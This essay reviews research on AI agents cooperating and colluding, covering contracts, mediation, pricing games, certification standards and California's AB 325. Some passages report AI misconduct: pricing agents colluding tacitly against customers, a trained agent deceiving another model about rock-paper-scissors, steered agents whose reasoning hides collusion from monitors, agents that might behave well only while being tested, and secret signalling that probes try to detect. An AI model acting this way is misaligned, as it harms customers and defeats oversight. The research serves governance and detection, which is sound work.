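Suppose two rival delivery firms share a loading bay, and each firm's agent decides when its van arrives. An agent cooperates by keeping to its time slot and defects by pushing in early. The payoffs, in dollars per delivery, form a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | B keeps its slot | B pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its slot | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
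| A pushes in | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A earns more by pushing in, whether B waits (4 instead of 3) or pushes in (2 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. Both therefore push in and earn 2 each, when they would have earned 3 each if both had waited.

Now suppose the bay's operator enforces a rule that any agent that pushes in pays the other party 2.50 dollars. If both push in, the payments cancel out:

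| | B keeps its slot | B pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its slot | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 2.50, B gets 1.50 |
| A pushes in | A gets 1.50, B gets 2.50 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A now earns $3 by waiting and $1.50 by pushing in. If B pushes in, A earns $2.50 by waiting and $2 by pushing in. Cooperation is the better choice whatever the other agent does, so neither agent needs to trust the other or care about the other's owner.

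The payment has to be more than 2 dollars, which is what an agent gives up by waiting while the other pushes in. With a payment of 1.50, an agent would still push in if it expected the other to. The operator must also catch enough offenders to keep the average payment above 2 dollars. A payment of 2.50 works only if the operator collects it more than 80 per cent of the time, while a payment of 5 dollars requires a rate above 40 per cent. The operator therefore needs reliable identities and records.

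### Four ways to change the game

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation pay for selfish agents. At the loading bay, they might work as follows:

- Repetition. The same two agents keep meeting and remember what happened. Suppose that after each delivery there is an 80 per cent chance of another, which makes five on average. Each agent waits until the other pushes in, and from then on always pushes in itself. Cooperating throughout is worth 5 × 3 = 15 dollars on average, while pushing in from the start is worth 4 + (4 × 2) = 12.
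- Reputation. Each agent meets a new partner every time but can look up that partner's record. An agent that pushed in yesterday may find that nobody waits for it today.
- Mediation. Agents may hand the decision to a scheduler whose rule is public. If both do so, it keeps both to their slots. If only one does, the scheduler pushes in on that agent's behalf, so the agent is never left waiting while the other takes its place.
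- Contracts. The agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, such as the 2.50 dollars.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a one-off game has an equilibrium, such as both agents pushing in, and another outcome is strictly better for every player, then rational players with access to mediation or contracts can achieve the better outcome's payoffs in a new equilibrium. This equilibrium is "subgame perfect", which means that no player could gain by abandoning its plan at any later stage, even after another player had broken theirs. The players would therefore be willing to carry out their threats.

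Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round, which for repetition at the loading bay means at least 50 per cent. The theorem covers reputation only when an agent can see its partner's record, the records of that partner's past partners, and so on. Without this information, an agent that pushed in to punish a cheat looks like a cheat itself. If agents see only their partner's own record, the proof gives a weaker guarantee, which may rest on threats that no agent would want to carry out.

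The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists but does not rule out the bad one. If a contract needs both signatures, an agent that expects the other to refuse gains nothing by signing, so both may refuse and push in as before. The bay's operator could prevent this by letting in only agents that accept the contract.

### How six models played

Language models may fail to find an equilibrium that a theorem says is there. To test this, Tewolde and colleagues had six models play one another: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without written reasoning. The models played five games and made more than 50,000 decisions. Four of the games were social dilemmas, in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off:

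- a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs from the loading bay
- a price war between two sellers
- an investment that relies on trust
- a common fund for three players

The fifth game, the stag hunt, served as a comparison because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in it. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. Under mediation and contracts, the models also proposed mediators or contracts and voted on which one to use. Each model then decided whether to accept the winning proposal, by delegating to the mediator or signing the contract.

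The scores below are averages over the four dilemmas. A score of 0 is what players get if everyone defects, and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | Not calculated |
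| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

With no mechanism, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost all the time. Contracts recovered about 80 per cent of the possible gain. The full form of reputation has the same theoretical guarantee but recovered less than a quarter.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that some mechanisms probably produce more cooperation because they are easier to understand. A contract states the new incentives, whereas an agent given a partner's record has to work out what that record predicts. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. Under reputation, 58 per cent of decisions involved uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism. The models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated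 than with partners that had no record. A marketplace might therefore get better results by showing agents a short record instead of a complete one.

The last column of the table shows a simulation of what might happen as users switch to the agents that earn most. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share of the population grew if it earned more than the average and shrank if it earned less. Without a mechanism, this pressure eliminated GPT-4o, the one model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it favoured cooperative play, and the agents achieved nearly all the possible gain. The simulation does not cover reputation, because agents change partners constantly under that mechanism, which did not fit the method.

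This result matters for standards because competition would help maintain the mechanism rather than weaken it. However, the simulation only changed the proportions of six existing models and did not include new agents built to exploit a contract or a mediator.

### Setting rules for the meeting place

A standard could set rules for the loading bay without regulating the agents' motives. The operator cannot see whether a visiting agent is generous, and the agent's owner could change its instructions at any time. But the operator can hold a deposit, and a certifier can send a van early to check that the $2.50 reaches the other firm.

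The best mechanism depends on what the operator controls. A platform for one-off sales cannot make the same buyer and seller meet again, but it can hold their money until both have done what they promised. A company that manages a warehouse could offer a scheduler. Repeated interaction needs no outside enforcement, so it suits suppliers who deal with each other every week.

A standard could also supply a tested contract template, so that weaker agents would not have to design their own. In the common-fund game, 94 per cent of the contracts that models proposed made contributing at least as good as holding back, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models produced a comparable contract only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

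How the agents record a contract also affects the results. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied a board game in which two players cross coloured squares and pay for each with a chip of the same colour. Each player starts with mostly one colour, so it often needs the other's chips. Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but 32 per cent of the promised payments did not happen.

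When a program enforced the payments that AI players had agreed, their combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at each turn, were less successful. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with one that a program enforced, and 46 per cent with one in ordinary language. Models with an ordinary-language contract made fewer extra trades, often because they treated the contract as covering everything they needed. A standard could therefore require terms that a program can carry out, at least for simple exchanges. Such terms are harder to write for events that nobody foresaw.

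### Mechanism cards

AI companies often publish a "model card" that describes what a model is for, how they tested it and where it falls short. Tewolde proposes a similar "mechanism card" for the systems through which agents cooperate. It would list the infrastructure a mechanism needs, its formal model and guarantees, the version tested, its performance and any safety failures. A certifier could use the card as a list of claims to check. The entries below are invented for the loading bay:

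| Part of the card | Example entry | What a certifier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Every agent has a lasting identity and leaves a deposit | Try to book with a forged identity or no deposit |
| Model and guarantee | With the stated payoffs, a charge of 2.50 dollars makes waiting the better choice | Redo the calculation and compare the payoffs with the firms' real costs |
| Version tested | A camera records arrivals, and version 3 of the software charges early vans | Send early and punctual vans, then count missed and mistaken charges |
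| Performance | Six named models kept their slots in 90 per cent of trials | Repeat the trials with other models, including weak ones |
| Known failures | Some agents signed contracts they had misread | Look for further cases in complaints and incident reports |

Checking the payoffs may be the most important step. Suppose that before a public holiday, pushing in while the other agent waits is worth 7 dollars instead of 4. After paying the charge, the agent has 4.50, more than the 3 it would get by waiting, so the guarantee fails even though the software works perfectly. A card should therefore state the range of payoffs for which the guarantee holds, and the operator could raise the charge on busy days.

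Certifying the bay would also help small developers, because their agents could use it without certificates of their own, as long as each had an identity and a deposit. But the certifier would still have to consider who else the agreement affects, since the same payments could enforce a promise to keep prices high.

### Prompting and training agents to cooperate

The alternative to changing the setting is to change the agents, and the easiest way is to instruct them to consider others or think about the long term. This can work when one company controls all the agents, for example when its delivery agents share a depot. Tewolde points out that in an open market, nobody can assume that every agent has received the same instruction. An owner who leaves it out may earn more.

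Instructions can also have unpredictable effects. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which two agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when researchers changed only the format of their personality descriptions. A certifier who tested one version of the instructions would therefore learn little about how agents behave under another.

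Training can change an agent more deeply, but the result depends on what the training rewards. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models to play a game in which two players repeatedly divide coins. In each round, the coins are worth ten times as much to one player as to the other, and each player has only part of the information needed to tell which. The players exchange messages before proposing a split. They do best over time if they are honest and let whoever values the coins more take them.

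When the researchers rewarded each agent for its own earnings, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, the agents learned to demand everything. Rewarding agents for the players' combined earnings made them generous but easy to exploit. A third method, Advantage Alignment, produced agents that mostly returned good treatment and punished bad:

| Agent | Average score against its own kind | Score against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
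|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Generous | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its advantage, A₁, which measures how much better the action turned out for the agent than expected. In simplified form, Advantage Alignment replaces this with:

A₁ + β × (the agent's recent advantages) × A₂

Here A₂ is the other player's advantage, and β sets its weight. The extra term strengthens actions that help the other player when the agent has been doing well, and weakens them when it has been doing badly. The agent thus learns to make its generosity depend on how well it has been doing.

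The researchers also trained a new agent against a fixed reciprocal one. The new agent learned to cooperate rather than exploit it, because cooperating earned the most. Another new agent, trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit that model. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock to get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

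The method is not yet reliable enough for a standard to prescribe. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo3, broke down. The reciprocal agents also took some advantage of generous ones. Merely prompting an agent to reciprocate worked in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two more complex games.

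Training helps where no operator can enforce a contract, but it depends on each developer doing it and on later updates not undoing it. A mechanism works with agents from any developer, but only where someone can identify the agents, observe what they do and collect the payments. A standard could require a tested contract at the loading bay and separately test whether agents reciprocate elsewhere.

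### Can agents cooperate because they are alike?

Two agents that run on the same model may make the same choice for the same reasons. If an agent at the loading bay knew that its rival would always choose as it did, it would have a reason to cooperate, because each would get 3 dollars if both cooperated and 2 dollars if both defected. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory supports it, because an agent's own choice counts as evidence about what the other will do. Under causal decision theory, the agent should ignore that link and defect, because its choice does not cause the other's.

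Suppose that both agents plan to push in, and that if one switches to waiting, the other will too with probability b. On the evidential view, switching is worth 3b on average and pushing in is worth 2, so switching is better if b is above two-thirds.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their opponent and had them play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated once similarity reached somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of cases at 80 per cent similarity, but never at higher levels.

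The source of the score had little effect on the models' behaviour. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score came from comparing coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised such scores as meaningless, but they too sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent.

Models also overestimated their similarity to one another. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, their answers often differed, but they still judged themselves very similar after reading each other's answers and explanations. When Kundu and colleagues based the similarity score on actual agreement in these answers, the models defected almost all the time and achieved under 2 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 62 per cent when they judged the similarity themselves.

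That mistake helped the players in the experiment because both made it. In a market, a dishonest agent could advertise a high score to get others to cooperate and then defect. A standard based on similarity would need an independent body to measure that similarity, using tests that predict how the two agents treat each other. A contract is a safer basis for now, because neither agent has to guess how the other thinks.

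### Weaker agents and simple games

A high average can hide large differences between agents. Under mediation, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85, but GPT-4o scored only 0.243, partly because it often failed to delegate. Under contracts, Gemini without written reasoning scored 1.138 and Claude scored 0.557. That version of Gemini earned more than full cooperation would have given it because other players paid it under the contracts they had signed. In the common-fund game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if everybody had held back, although its results varied greatly between runs.

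The board game gave mixed evidence about contracts between unequal players. Contracts to pay for particular squares raised the average score of the player in the weaker position by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the stronger player's score. Contracts to share points at the end were often lopsided. On 39 per cent of the boards where one player was in a stronger position, only one player received any points from the other.

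Studies of buying and selling found similar risks. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that people with less capable agents could lose significant amounts of money to people with stronger agents. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that weaker models made most of the unsafe agreements, and that the division of the gains depended heavily on which companies' models were negotiating. Testing an agent only against copies of itself would not reveal these problems, so a certifier should also test it against different agents and report how much the weaker agent earns as well as the total. A standard could also limit the payments in a contract to what is needed to deter cheating.

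CoopEval used games with fixed, known payoffs, no more than three players and perfect enforcement. At a real loading bay, the firms would argue about whether a van was early and how much the delay had cost. Tilli's objection that models may recognise familiar games also applies. The researchers removed the games' names, but in one answer quoted in the paper, Gemini 3 Flash identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs alone.

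The ranking of the four mechanisms is also provisional, because the researchers tested only one or two versions of each. Reputation might do better if agents shared a rule for judging past conduct, such as not marking an agent down for pushing in to punish a cheat. Contracts might do worse if agents had to negotiate every clause instead of voting on complete proposals.

### What agent protocols supply and lack

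Agents from different companies already communicate through shared protocols. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares five of them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Agent-to-Agent (A2A) lets agents find each other and hand over tasks. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) provides standard messages for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering an offer. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) directs messages between agents and gives them identities without a central register. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, adds public registers of identities, feedback and independent checks.

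These protocols supply some of what the four mechanisms need:

| Mechanism | What the protocols supply | What somebody would still have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Ways to recognise the same agent again | A reason for the agents to keep dealing with each other |
| Reputation | A register of feedback in ERC-8004 | A shared rule for judging past conduct |
| Mediation | A way to delegate a task in A2A | A mediator with a public, tested rule |
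| Contracts | Messages for making and accepting offers in ACP | Enforcement of the agreed payments |

None of the five protocols includes voting, which the models in CoopEval used to choose a contract or mediator. None provides a way to pass a disputed decision to a person in authority, and none keeps a complete record that would let an auditor reconstruct how agents reached a decision. Kang and Diponegoro treated payments and incentives as a separate layer and did not assess them. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) concludes that MCP and A2A do not guarantee that agents can work together economically, even if the agents can exchange messages.

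Agents can negotiate over A2A, but its specification does not define how to negotiate or resolve a conflict, according to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026). A signature can prove which agent made an offer, but not whether the offer is honest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found no earlier work on checking the strategies agents use when they negotiate through protocols like A2A.

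A2A allows extensions that add new data and new steps, so developers could use one to add a standard contract or mediator. When Kang and Diponegoro reviewed A2A in June 2026, its four official example extensions covered security, timestamps, tracing and gateways, and nobody had proposed an extension for collective decisions.

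## How can a standard allow cooperation and forbid collusion?

A contract that makes two delivery agents take turns at a loading bay can also make two sellers keep their prices high. The sellers can face exactly the same payoffs as the delivery firms, with undercutting in place of pushing in. The two cases differ only in what happens to everybody else. In this invented example, the outsiders are the people waiting for parcels and the sellers' customers:

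| | Each agent's owner gets | Outsiders get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vans push in | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Both vans keep their slots | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Both sellers undercut | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Both sellers keep prices high | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The sellers together gain 2 dollars, and their customers lose 4. A test that measures only how readily an agent cooperates would give both pairs the same score. One game in the CoopEval experiments was a price war between two sellers, so the models scored higher in it if they did not undercut each other.

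A standard therefore needs an outsider test, which compares how other people fare when the agents coordinate with how they would fare if each agent acted alone. Losses from ordinary competition should not count, such as when the two delivery firms save time at the bay, cut their prices and may draw customers from a third firm. Outsiders can also lose when nobody has agreed to anything. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes "vertical tacit collusion", in which online platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, at the consumers' expense.

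### A pricing game with a score for collusion

Competition law in the largest economies punishes sellers who agree to fix prices, but mostly permits tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high by watching and matching one another without an agreement. Riemer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* that AI agents that reason in writing tend towards tacit collusion. They want governments to require a certificate of good behaviour before such an agent may make decisions that affect markets.

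Their evidence comes from a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete by setting prices. Two agents each choose a price in every one of 300 rounds. Each sees both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and neither can send messages. A unit costs 1 dollar to make. The products differ slightly, so the dearer seller keeps some of its customers. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first seller sells this many units:

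q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The final 1 represents customers who buy from neither. At a price of 1.473 dollars, neither seller can earn more by changing its own price alone, and each makes 22.30 dollars a round. This is the competitive benchmark. A monopolist who owned both sellers would charge 1.925 dollars and make 33.75 from each. The profit gain, Δ, measures where the agents fall between the two:

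Δ = (average profit − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30)

A profit gain of 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect monopoly. When the prompt told the agents only to maximise long-run profit, they made an average of $27.36 a round, a profit gain of 0.442. This means they captured 44 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

Riemer and colleagues then tried to make the agents compete. The last column of the table shows the estimated benefit, in dollars, that customers get in each round beyond what they pay, calculated by applying the demand formula to each average price.

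| | Average price | Profit gain | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.473 | 0 | 72 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.925 | 1 | 33 |
| Prompt to maximise profit | 1.669 | 0.442 | 54 |
| The same, plus "avoid collusion" | 1.900 | 0.188 | 35 |
| The same, plus a definition of a cartel | 2.068 | 0.013 | 23 |
| Prompt to maximise profit, with internal steering | 1.494 | 0.013 | 70 |

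Judged by profit alone, giving the agents a definition of a cartel worked as well as steering the model's internal activity. But the agents that read the definition charged more than a monopolist would. They drove away so many customers that their profits fell to the competitive level, which left both sellers and customers worse off. If a certificate required only that the profit gain be at most 0.05, both versions would pass with the same score. A certifier could catch the difference by also requiring an average price within 5 cents of the competitive one.

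### Larger models and plain instructions

Most of these results come from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The extra instructions seem to have confused it, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them. When an instruction to avoid collusion was added to a prompt that mentioned only profit, GPT-5.4's profit gain fell from 0.202 to 0.000 and its average price fell from $1.554 to $1.474.

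This weakens the claim that agents collude even when their owners tell them not to. The problem remains, because a seller has to want to give the instruction. Without it, GPT-5.4 earned about 10 per cent more than under competition. A standard could require both the instruction and a test of whether the agent obeys it, which would take much less work than altering a model's internal activity.

Other capable models have shown stronger tendencies. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) ran nine models in a similar game with the same measure. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.978 and GPT-5 scored 0.561. With three, the scores fell to 0.359 and 0.271. Five of the six open-weight models earned less than the competitive profit when there were two sellers, so a low score may mean only that a model prices badly.

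### What the agents write and what they charge

To test whether an investigator could find collusion in an agent's written reasoning, Riemer and colleagues steered the small model to collude more or less. They ran ten games and, from each round, played ten short continuations to estimate whether play from that point led to higher or lower profits. They then picked the 50 rounds with the largest shifts towards collusion and the 50 with the largest shifts towards competition. They used the difference in the model's internal activity between these two groups as the direction for steering it in new games.

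The strongest push towards competition gave a profit gain of 0.013, and the strongest push towards collusion gave 0.781, more than the 0.611 the agents reached when openly prompted to collude. Yet the agents' reasoning read much the same whichever way they were pushed. When another copy of the model judged whether an agent was colluding, the average probability of a "yes" was 32.4 per cent for the most competitive agents and 33.7 per cent for the most collusive. None of the seven models used as judges detected the change in behaviour, and one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, rated the competitive agents as more likely to be colluding.

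However, steering is an artificial intervention and may make reasoning and conduct differ more than they do in ordinary use. The judges' task was also easier when the prompt told agents to collude, with the small model's average suspicion score rising from 3.4 to 6.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Lee and Park found that agents' reasoning can be honest even when their prices are high. They compared the attitude each agent expressed, such as competitive or cooperative, with the prices it set. The two matched most closely in the Claude models, which wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly. This qualifies Riemer and colleagues' view that written reasoning was never a reliable sign of what drives prices. But an honest remark that matching a rival avoids a price war would not prove a conspiracy, because a human manager may lawfully do the same. Both teams conclude that examiners should measure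 prices.

### Riemer and colleagues' principles for a certificate

Riemer and colleagues leave the design of a full certificate to others, but they set out four principles:

- The test markets stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers cannot tune an agent to them.
- The examiner measures prices and profits, not stated intentions. The agent must price sensibly near the competitive level, which rules out the agents that read the definition of a cartel.
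- The agent plays against copies of itself, agents that are known to collude and agents that are known to compete.
- The certificate applies to one fixed prompt template. Extra instructions, further training or changes to the model's internal activity void it.

They also warn that an agent may recognise the test and compete only while it lasts.

The principle about opponents matters because one well-behaved agent may not change a market. When Riemer and colleagues steered only one of three sellers, they found no statistically significant effect on average prices or profits. Customers might therefore gain little from one certified seller if its rivals collude.

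A certificate could be narrow, covering one product, prompt, price range and region, or broad, covering a model in many uses. Riemer and colleagues see some hope for a broad certificate because the steering method worked at other price levels, and the same examples of reasoning could steer most of the Qwen3 models they tried. But if agents are this easy to steer, a seller could also push a certified one back towards collusion.

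Later experiments support narrow certificates. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, put Google's Gemini 3 Flash in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Customers kept 15 per cent of the total gains from trade when each agent set a price every round after reading the full history, including its rival's prices. They kept 95 per cent when each agent revised its strategy only every 25 or 50 rounds and read a summary of its own results.

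Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a second market with less similar products to find out which difference mattered. Prices stayed high when an agent gave probabilities for several prices instead of naming one. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, cut the excess price roughly in half.

Requiring sellers to hide rivals' prices from their agents would not be enough to prevent collusion, though. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and raised its own prices as the rival raised its prices. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, although a unit cost 0.10 to make. A single run shows that this can happen, but not how often.

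A certificate for a pricing agent should specify the agent's whole configuration, including what the agent sees and how often it acts, and the tests should cover several kinds of market and opponent. A model's developer could certify a default configuration to spare small sellers the cost of testing, but sellers who changed it would need their own test.

### Would agents collude in real markets?

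Riemer and colleagues simulated two sellers in a game much simpler than a real market, where costs change, new competitors enter and demand is uncertain. When they varied demand at random by up to 50 per cent, the profit gain stayed at about the same level, 0.461. They argue that dismissing the results because the game is simple would rule out any study by simulation, and that real markets also have features that make collusion easier, such as regular seasons and familiar competitors.

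The last part of the reply is too confident. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested agents that differed from one another, as those of real companies probably would. A "patient" agent's prompt told it to maximise profit over a long period:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
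| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion mostly disappeared with five sellers and weakened when the agents had different goals or information. A difference in model size hardly affected collusion, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

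There is also evidence from real markets, although it concerns earlier pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that where two firms competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to require a certificate from every seller, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. A regulator could start with markets that have two to four large sellers, where the experiments found the biggest price rises. A shop with fifty competitors could use a pricing agent without a certificate.

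### Is parallel pricing lawful anyway?

Critics ask why software should meet a stricter rule than a petrol station owner, who may legally match the price of the competitor across the road. Riemer and colleagues answer that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it difficult to sustain without talking to each other. They argue that AI agents remove that difficulty.

This answer depends on evidence that agents are better at tacit collusion than people in the same market, and Riemer and colleagues did not test people. A stronger argument for a separate rule is practical. A court can hardly order the station's owner to forget the price across the road, but a certifier can hide that price from an agent, run the agent again and see what changes. A standard can also specify exactly which configuration is acceptable, so sellers know in advance how to comply.

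Critics also say that existing law is enough, because courts can infer an agreement from economic evidence. Riemer and colleagues reply that high prices have innocent causes too. A regulator that looks only at results may punish sellers who did nothing wrong, or may fail to act because it cannot show why prices rose. Riemer and colleagues are right about agents that never communicate, but the law already reaches further when sellers share data or software. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its rent-setting software used landlords' competitively sensitive data.

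### California's AB 325

California has extended its law in this direction with Assembly Bill 325, which the governor signed on 6 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). The law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*. The definition applies even if the data is public. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends.

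An early draft of California's law would have banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data, but legislators dropped the ban, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). They also made it easier to start a case. A complaint alleging a conspiracy does not need the facts that federal courts generally require to exclude the possibility that the sellers acted independently.

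AB 325 would help customers whose landlords or shops all follow one supplier's recommendations, but it would probably not reach the agents in Riemer and colleagues' game. Businesses with their own pricing tools "remain unaffected", according to a statement quoted in Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. Two sellers whose agents run on the same model might arguably share an algorithm, but customers would still have to prove an agreement or coercion. A certificate based on measured prices needs no such proof, so it could cover such cases.

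### Fines, confessions and market design

Governments have long fought human cartels, and some of their methods may work on AI agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts these methods into five groups: sanctions, rewards for reporting a cartel, monitoring, market design and governance.

Sanctions could include fines, a lower reputation score or a ban from a marketplace. A developer can evade a ban by changing the agent slightly and releasing it as a new one, but a marketplace could prevent this by banning the agent's owner, if it has verified who that is. As at the loading bay, a penalty works only if it exceeds what the agent gains by misbehaving. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which a large enough penalty for above-average prices almost eliminated collusion among simple learning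 agents. Riemer and colleagues used another copy of their small model as a "warden" to fine the sellers, and the profit gain fell only from 0.442 to 0.393. They had told the warden to fine as little as possible, and the fines came to about 4 per cent of profits.

Rewards for reporting have broken up large cartels. The truck manufacturer MAN told the European Commission about a price-fixing cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros, while others in the cartel paid 2.93 billion in total. Idowu and colleagues suggest that the first agent to stop colluding and hand over its records should receive similar immunity. They expect this to work particularly well against tacit collusion, which seems doubtful because an agent that only matched its rival's prices has no secret agreement to reveal, and its owner may not know that it did anything wrong.

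Market design looks more promising. The European Commission found that container shipping companies were using public announcements to signal future price rises, and made them stop publishing such plans. An online marketplace could similarly stop sellers' agents from announcing future prices. Bichler and colleagues suggest that marketplaces could give agents delayed or averaged data instead of every rival's current price. A certifier can easily check such a rule, although experiments by Bichler and colleagues show that it does not guarantee low prices.

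### Looking for collusion inside the agents

Examiners can also look for collusion in the agents' internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) attach a probe to each agent and combine the readings, because an examiner does not know in advance which agents are colluding.

The researchers trained the probes on committee discussions in which some agents had been told to collude, then tested them on blackjack games in which agents secretly shared information about the cards through innocent-looking public signals. On each of four models, the best method scored at least 0.99 at separating colluding from honest games, where guessing would score 0.5. Claude Sonnet, which read only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding games even after seeing examples from the committee discussions.

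The probes worked less well on collusion that arose without instructions, which is also the hardest kind to find by reading. In one such setting, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 episodes. Agents that drift towards high prices because their prompts mention only profit are in this group. An examiner would also need access to the internal activity of every seller's agent, including agents that run on rival companies' models. For now, probes could help a marketplace that runs all the agents itself, but a certificate for pricing agents should be based mainly on prices.

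### A draft criterion

A blanket ban on contact between competitors' agents would prevent some collusion, but it would also stop the delivery firms from taking turns. Idowu and colleagues warn that severe penalties for coordination can make agents so cautious that they avoid useful cooperation. A standard could instead allow coordination under three conditions:

1. **Purpose.** The agents' owners state in writing what the agents may coordinate on and why. Agents of competing businesses may not coordinate on prices, output, wages or which customers each will serve.
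2. **Outsiders.** The owners list the groups that the coordination is likely to affect. No group may end up worse off, beyond a stated margin, than if each agent had acted alone. Losses from ordinary competition do not count, and neither do a criminal's losses.
3. **Evidence.** An independent tester runs the agents with and without coordination, against varied opponents, and measures the result for each group. The owners keep the agents' messages so that an auditor can check whether they went beyond the stated purpose.

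An agent that sets prices would need to have its prices tested even if it never sends a message. Otherwise two sellers could collude without communicating and still pass.

The delivery agents meet the criterion if their purpose is to settle the order of arrival and if parcels arrive no later than before. The two sellers fail it. The first condition rules out their real purpose if they declare it, and if they declare a harmless one instead, the tester finds that their customers' benefit has fallen from 6 to 2.

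### Agents that share security warnings

A harder case is a group of four competing online shops whose agents warn one another about fraud. When one agent discovers a thief who sends forged receipts, it passes on the method and the delivery address. The purpose is legitimate, but competitors are exchanging information about customers, which could also help them collude. Suppose the tester simulates a month of trading and gets these results:

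| Measure | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| The four shops' losses to fraud | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| A fifth shop's losses to fraud | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| Honest customers who wrongly lose a refund | 40 | 55 |
| Average price of the same basket of goods | $100.00 | $99.60 |

Prices have not risen, so there is no sign of a cartel. But with a margin of 10 per cent, the arrangement fails the second condition in two ways. Thieves have moved on to the fifth shop, which does not receive the warnings. A larger number of honest customers are also being refused refunds, perhaps because they live in the same building as a thief.

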